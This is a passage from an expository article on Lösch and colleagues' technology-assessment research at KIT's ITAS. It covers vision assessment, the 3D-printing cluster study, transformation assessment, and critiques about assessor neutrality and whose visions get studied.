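The project also led to a jointly written discussion paper. ITAS and its Viennese counterpart held a workshop in Karlsruhe in March 2016, and 23 participants published the results that December as *Technikfolgenabschätzung von soziotechnischen Zukünften* (Lösch, Böhle and colleagues 2016). They recommend that researchers combine two kinds of analysis. One examines "society in the futures", meaning the present interests, fears and power relations that people express in their ideas of the future. The other examines "futures in society", the effects of those ideas. The first is close to the approach of Grunwald, who co-wrote the paper, and the second is close to Lösch's.

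They also want TA practitioners to point out the options that a vision leaves out. If the debate on care for the elderly is about robots, for example, someone should ask whether reorganising nursing homes would help more.

The most uncomfortable demand is that TA practitioners analyse their own scenarios in the same way as everyone else's. Clients increasingly ask them to write scenarios and help develop visions, as well as to assess other people's, and even an assessment changes the debate it is about. The paper concludes that TA has no neutral observer's position, and that practitioners should also treat the people they advise as producers of knowledge.

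Lösch (2017), in *Technology assessment of sociotechnical futures*, tried to make this workable by applying the four functions to TA. At a public consultation, for example, practitioners could ask what conclusions they draw from the vision, which discussions and alliances result, and whom they are pushing to take a position. He admits that practitioners cannot fully know their own effects. But since every assessment helps to spread the vision it assesses, he thinks they should also propose their own visions and explain where they stand. This openness would let others criticise the assessors, but it wouldn't help the assessors notice faults in their own visions.

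An English version, *Technology Assessment of Socio-Technical Futures* (Lösch, Böhle and colleagues, 2019), is the last chapter of *Socio-Technical Futures Shaping the Present* (Lösch, Grunwald and colleagues, 2019), which Lösch edited with Grunwald and the Berlin sociologists Martin Meister and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer. The book's 13 chapters cover a much wider range of cases than Lösch's own project, including genetically modified crops in India, urban transport in Hamburg and "Industrie 4.0", the German programme for digital manufacturing. Lösch also wrote a chapter with Heil and Schneider on how the use of visions shapes constellations of power.

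### Nordmann's objection

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who had worked with Lösch on nanotechnology in Darmstadt, has the more basic worry that imagining futures can blind people to the present. He used the phrase "tunnel visions" in the title of a 2013 article. In 2014 he argued against guiding innovation by visions that look some fifty years ahead. He thinks responsible innovators should start from society's current problems and develop solutions to them.

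In *Responsibilization through visions*, Lösch, Schneider and Heil reply that Nordmann doesn't say who is responsible for anticipating these solutions well. They argue that answering this question would again require studying how people produce and distribute responsibilities when they anticipate the future. The question is fair, but it doesn't answer the complaint about blindness.

Their focus on present effects answers part of it. Researchers can observe that an energy company is asking households to change their habits today without believing in the smart grid of 2050. Studying the vision this way can direct attention back to people its supporters have overlooked.

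But the vision still determines what the researchers study. Someone who starts from the smart grid will find out why customers are reluctant to be flexible, but may never ask whether they can pay their electricity bills. Nordmann also signed the discussion paper, and its nursing-home example is closer to what he wants. A researcher who starts from the shortage of care can treat the robot as one proposal among several and also study problems for which nobody has yet produced an attractive vision.

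## 3D printing, transformation assessment and current work

In the smart-grid research, Lösch followed a single vision, the one the federal government had adopted. Other visions of the energy transition included regions that would supply their own energy and a system based entirely on renewables and lower consumption. In *Clash of Visions*, Hausstein and Lösch (2020) treat this focus on a single vision as a general weakness of vision assessment. Alexandra Hausstein is a sociologist and the managing director of KIT's Institute of Technology Futures.

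### Competing visions

Hausstein and Lösch speak of a "transformational imperative" when people present a problem, such as climate change or social inequality, as requiring immediate and far-reaching change. People can accept the imperative and still disagree about what to do. In transport, for instance, some want self-driving or electric cars, while others want sharing schemes or a city without cars. Supporters of each vision dismiss the others as undesirable or unfeasible. This makes the future a political matter in the present, because whoever prevails gains money, attention and influence over policy.

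Hausstein and Lösch also take from Kean Birch's work on the bioeconomy the idea that a convincing vision is an economic asset, because an industry can attract capital with goods that exist only as promises. They also draw on the sociologist Jens Beckert, who attributes capitalism's preoccupation with the future to competition, which makes firms look for new opportunities, and credit, which lets them use future capital now. But they think Beckert concentrates on expectations that already dominate a market and doesn't sufficiently explain how those expectations became dominant.

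Hausstein and Lösch find part of an answer in the smart grid. The vision used in the field trials had already absorbed pieces of several others, including active households, regional self-regulation and control by artificial intelligence. So a vision can become dominant by taking in parts of its rivals as well as by excluding them, and the rivals change in response. This seems plausible, and would help explain why the smart grid meant such different things to people. But Hausstein and Lösch don't trace any particular demand from one vision into another. The article is mostly a research programme, and they say that nobody yet knows why some visions gain power and others do not. They also note that they don't mean cause and effect when they write about a vision's "effectiveness". That caution is reasonable for an observer, but it becomes a problem once the researchers try to have an effect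 themselves.

### The study in the 3D-printing cluster

Lösch's team had begun trying this in 2019, in the research cluster 3D Matter Made to Order. More than 100 scientists from KIT and Heidelberg University work there on scalable 3D printing, which turns a digital blueprint directly into a physical object. Lösch describes the study in his chapter for *Vision Assessment* (2022), by Frey, Dobroc and colleagues.

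The cluster claimed in its publicity that 3D printing could change the world in this century as much as Gutenberg's movable type did in the fifteenth. Lösch found, however, that this vision played only a small part in the laboratories. The researchers were developing new molecular materials, laser printing methods and scaffolds for growing cells, and they chose their work according to current needs and opportunities to collaborate.

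This differed from both of his earlier cases. Nanotechnology researchers had defined their own work by contrast with the fanciful robots, and participants in the smart-grid trials had used the shared vision to coordinate. The 3D-printing vision served neither purpose in the laboratory, so the assessors would have to rework it before it could have any effect there, which Lösch calls "modulation". He wanted to add social content to a purely technological vision so that the scientists would think more about the social and ecological consequences of their research.

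The team first searched scientific and public debates outside the laboratories for what Lösch calls key narratives. Schneider, Maximilian Roßmann and Lösch published these in a 2020 report, *Sociotechnical Visions of 3D Printing – After the First Hype?* One narrative is about shaping the world "atom by atom and bit by bit", which sounds much like early nanotechnology. Others present 3D printing as a way to empower communities or save resources. A chemist could use these narratives to compare a new printing material with what people elsewhere were promising the technology would do.

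The next step was to write scenarios. ITAS lists two online workshops in 2021: a scientific symposium with an expert scenario workshop on 23 and 24 March, and another scenario workshop on 20 October, about future paths of 3D printing "in our society". According to Lösch, the scenario work involved natural scientists and engineers, social scientists and humanities scholars, people from fields that use 3D printing, and interested members of the public. They produced scenarios about sustainability and social inclusion, which were meant to help match laboratory developments to social needs. Roßmann, Schneider, Mariana Leshkovych and Lösch covered the move from visions to scenarios in a second report that year.

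Lösch says the result was increased reflexivity in research and development. But his chapter mostly describes what the narratives and scenarios are *meant* to do. He gives no example of a scientist who chose a different material or application because of them, and does not say that the cluster revised its vision. He also doesn't report measuring the scientists' thinking before and after the workshops. The study therefore shows that laboratory scientists and outsiders can write scenarios together, but not whether this changed the research.

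In another chapter of the book, Roßmann offers a theory of how visionary stories influence what people do together. People can compare a hypothetical future with their beliefs about the present and change what they expect of it, which may motivate them for a long time. Stories can also work more subtly, through repetition, media presence and the teller's authority. A scenario workshop relies on deliberate comparison, whereas a slogan about Gutenberg probably works mostly by repetition. One could test this by interviewing the same scientists a year later.

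The project also led to a paper, *Transformative Vision Assessment and 3-D Printing Futures*, published in an engineering management journal in 2023. The group calls vision assessment "transformative" when it deliberately tries to change visions. Lösch, Roßmann and Schneider had divided such work into indirect and direct kinds in 2021. Indirect work produces knowledge that others can use, for example by widening a vision or discussing it with the people concerned. Direct work tries to put a vision into practice, for example in a real-world laboratory, where researchers and residents try out changes on site. The 3D-printing workshops look more like the indirect kind.

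### Analysis, evaluation and shaping

Schneider and several co-authors (2023) turned this experience into a short orientation framework for other researchers. Lösch led the project and wrote the preface. The framework covers three kinds of work, which are analysing a vision, evaluating it and trying to shape it, but has no standard study design. Researchers can stop after the analysis. They have to analyse a vision before they evaluate it, and should do both before they try to shape it.

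In the analysis, they find out who talks about the vision and in which media, what problem it is supposed to solve, and who is asked to take part. They also examine which existing technologies and institutions it depends on and how these have changed. For the Gutenberg promise, this could mean reading the cluster's publicity, interviewing its scientists and critics, and observing a laboratory.

Researchers evaluate the vision by five criteria: whether it contributes to sustainability, whether it is compatible with democratic decisions, whether different groups have a say in what it means, how plausible it is, and whether it connects to anything in the present. Suggested methods range from environmental life-cycle assessments to the analysis of arguments and conflicts. The five criteria include some of the ethical criteria that Lösch, Schneider and Heil lacked in 2017. Schneider and his co-authors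 don't rank them, so if a vision did well on sustainability because it left little room for democratic objection, an assessor would have to decide which matters more.

To shape a vision, researchers look for alternatives, develop new visions with other people, and use these to influence research or policy. They might hold a citizens' jury, borrow from utopian literature, or advise a funding agency not to base its decisions on an oversimplified vision.

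The order makes sense, but it leaves a lot of freedom, as the 3D-printing case shows. The analysis found that the vision hardly mattered in the laboratory. The team then set out to give it a role, though one could also have concluded that the vision needed no further attention.

The framework also has no separate step for checking whether the shaping worked. Philipp Frey and Christoph Schneider had recommended such checks in their chapter of the 2022 book, suggesting that companion projects could study the effects of using visions strategically. By 2024 the group was giving talks on evaluating and improving its own methods.

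### From visions to transformations

Lösch's most recent proposal concerns whole transformations. He developed it at ITAS with Janine Gondolf, Christian Büscher and Ulrich Ufer, and the group presented it at six conferences in 2024, including ones in Graz and Amsterdam. A chapter on it appeared in 2025 in a volume on TA methods edited by Michael Ornetzeder.

Transformation assessment examines "proclaimed" transformations, which are large changes that somebody has announced and wants to bring about. In *Transformationen analysieren, bewerten und gestalten mit Transformation Assessment*, Gondolf, Lösch and colleagues propose to study such a transformation's potential for change and its effects on different parts of society, its promises, and the historical circumstances in which it arose, as well as how these three influence one another. In *Towards a transformation assessment*, they describe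 the approach as a combination of systems theory, anthropology and vision assessment. The approach aims to give transformation projects some orientation and to get people to reflect on the projects' promises and consequences.

In studying the German energy transition, for example, a vision assessor might begin with the smart grid and look at how people use the idea. Someone doing transformation assessment would begin with the transition itself and treat the smart grid as one of its promises. They would also ask how the transition affects the economy, the law and private households, and why the government committed to it when it did, which vision assessment can only partly answer.

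The working steps have changed less than the object of study. The title of the 2025 chapter again lists analysing, evaluating and helping to shape as the researchers' tasks. Lösch, Gondolf and colleagues (2024), in *Transformation Assessment*, likewise call the approach an "operationalization of established TA approaches", which suggests that it is new mostly in how it combines them.

In Lösch's earlier work, it was hard to separate the effect of the smart-grid vision from that of federal money. Studying the whole transformation deals with this difficulty because it includes both. But it is much harder to say where the energy transition starts and stops than to count the documents that contain a picture of a submarine, as Lösch did.

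### The research group and its recent work

ITAS gives three aims for Lösch's research group in *Research group "Socio-Technical Futures and Policies"*. The group develops vision assessment further and studies how developments in different places and periods come together in transformations. It looks for theories and methods to identify the problems that arise when whole systems change, and for ways to put sustainable transformations into practice. It also examines what position TA should take in global science policy and which networks it needs for this. ITAS lists Lösch as the only member, but he works with people from other groups at the institute.

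His staff page lists two current projects, but at least one seems to be over, since ITAS dates it from 2020 to 2022 in *Socio-technical futures as socio-epistemic practices*. The team planned small case studies as the basis for an "analytical matrix", a grid of questions that any TA project could use. The cases included food from microalgae, open-source software and technology designed by a company's own workforce. The 2023 framework came out of this project and is probably the matrix under another name. The other project is the 3D-printing study. Its most recent publication on the staff page is a 2024 chapter about whether such work can help shape digital culture democratically.

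Lösch has also worked on the history of his field. *Back to the Roots* (2025) traces how the concepts of TA developed in Germany and has an introduction on the early period. Grunwald edited the book, and Lösch was probably a co-editor, since both the book and its introduction are on his publication list. A talk on the same subject followed in June 2026, at a Munich workshop about 50 years of evaluating technology. A talk in Darmstadt in April 2026 was about why every new technology needs TA. The reason given in its title is that technical innovations are "socio-technical by 'nature'".

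The publication list also includes a dissertation on artificial intelligence by Bareis (2025). *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race* examines the rhetoric of states that compete over AI and includes an article on how trust and AI become linked. Lösch was its first examiner, but he does not necessarily share its conclusions. In the 2022 book he mentions AI in passing, as a means of controlling smart grids and, with his co-authors, as one of several technologies that are the subject of visions. A bookseller credits him with a book called *Superintelligenz?*, but ITAS does not list it, and it is probably by another person with the same name.

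### Can an assessor take part and keep a distance?

Assessors who help write a vision have a reason to judge it favourably. The usual reply at ITAS, as in the 2016 discussion paper, is that no assessor was ever neutral. Frey and Schneider add that merely choosing a subject draws attention to some futures and away from others, and that asking an engineer about ethics in an interview may change what the engineer imagines. Like Lösch in 2017, they want assessors to say where they stand, which for them means arguing for visions that serve sustainability and democracy. They also think a concrete proposal, such as a publicly owned social media platform, is easier to criticise than an abstract goal such as "strengthening democracy".

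This is a good answer to anyone who believes an assessor can be perfectly neutral, but assessors can be more or less involved. An auditor also affects the company whose books she checks, yet most people would not want her to write its business plan. Frey and Schneider go quite far in recommending strategic partnerships with the labour and environmental movements. Such partnerships may be harder for ITAS than for most university departments, since it also advises a parliament whose parties disagree about both movements.

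Members of the group disagree about this. Frey and Schneider concede in a footnote that arguing for a particular vision can help close a debate that they want to open. In the same book, Hausstein wants researchers to question every attempt to claim the future, and to defend the fact that nobody can control it.

The 3D-printing study raises a more ordinary problem, the researchers' lack of distance from the cluster. The team worked inside it and reported to its coordinating committee. The team's scenarios were meant to prompt reflection on how 3D printing can and should help with society's large problems. People who start from that question are unlikely to conclude that the money would do more good elsewhere. Having someone outside the team run the companion studies that Frey and Schneider suggest would restore some distance.

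### Whose visions?

Martin Sand worked on the ITAS vision project that began in 2014 and later moved to Delft University of Technology. In *On "not having a future"*, Sand (2019) objects that TA has paid most attention to the visions of a small group of well-off, highly educated men from the Northern Hemisphere. He takes an example from McCray's history of visioneering. In August 1977 the physicist Gerard O'Neill presented plans for space colonies to about a thousand enthusiasts at a Los Angeles museum. Outside, laid-off workers held signs reading "Jobs on Earth, Not in Space".

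Sand distinguishes several senses in which such people might "not have a future". They may lack the education to judge a new technology, or have lost hope. They may want something that doesn't look like a technological vision, or have a clear idea of the future that nobody in power listens to. The remedy depends on the problem. Lessons in scenario writing could help someone who lacks the education, but would do little for someone whom policymakers ignore.

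Sand also warns against assuming that everyone needs a grand vision. Opponents of Stuttgart 21, the rebuilding of Stuttgart's main railway station, wanted among other things to save 300 trees. Up to 100,000 people protested, and the Greens, who opposed the project, then came to power in the state. The project went ahead, but the wish to save trees had affected politics more than many technological visions do. Sand thinks that training people like these protesters to imagine high-tech futures could impose on them a way of thinking they don't value.

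Frey and Schneider largely accept the complaint and attribute the problem to how TA gets its work. A need for research usually becomes apparent once a vision has attracted interest in politics and business, and many of these visions come from elite scientists, technology companies or government programmes. They want assessors to help employees, patients and others develop and publicise their own ideas. Schneider's framework accordingly includes the question of who should have *less* influence on a vision. Some of the group's cases, such as the one on workforce-led technology, also fall outside Sand's description. Lösch's publication list includes a study of degrowth, the idea that rich economies should shrink, which is not a vision of the technology industry.

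The 3D-printing study fits the description better. The scientists had chosen the technology before members of the public joined, and the people invited were already interested. Someone who cared more about finding a job could have said so at a workshop, but the scenarios would still have been about 3D printing. Hausstein and Lösch's proposal to compare competing visions would make it easier to include such a person's concerns, if researchers also look for wishes that nobody has written up as a vision. Transformation assessment has a similar limit, because it starts from changes that somebody has proclaimed, and governments and large organisations can proclaim changes much more easily than laid-off workers can.
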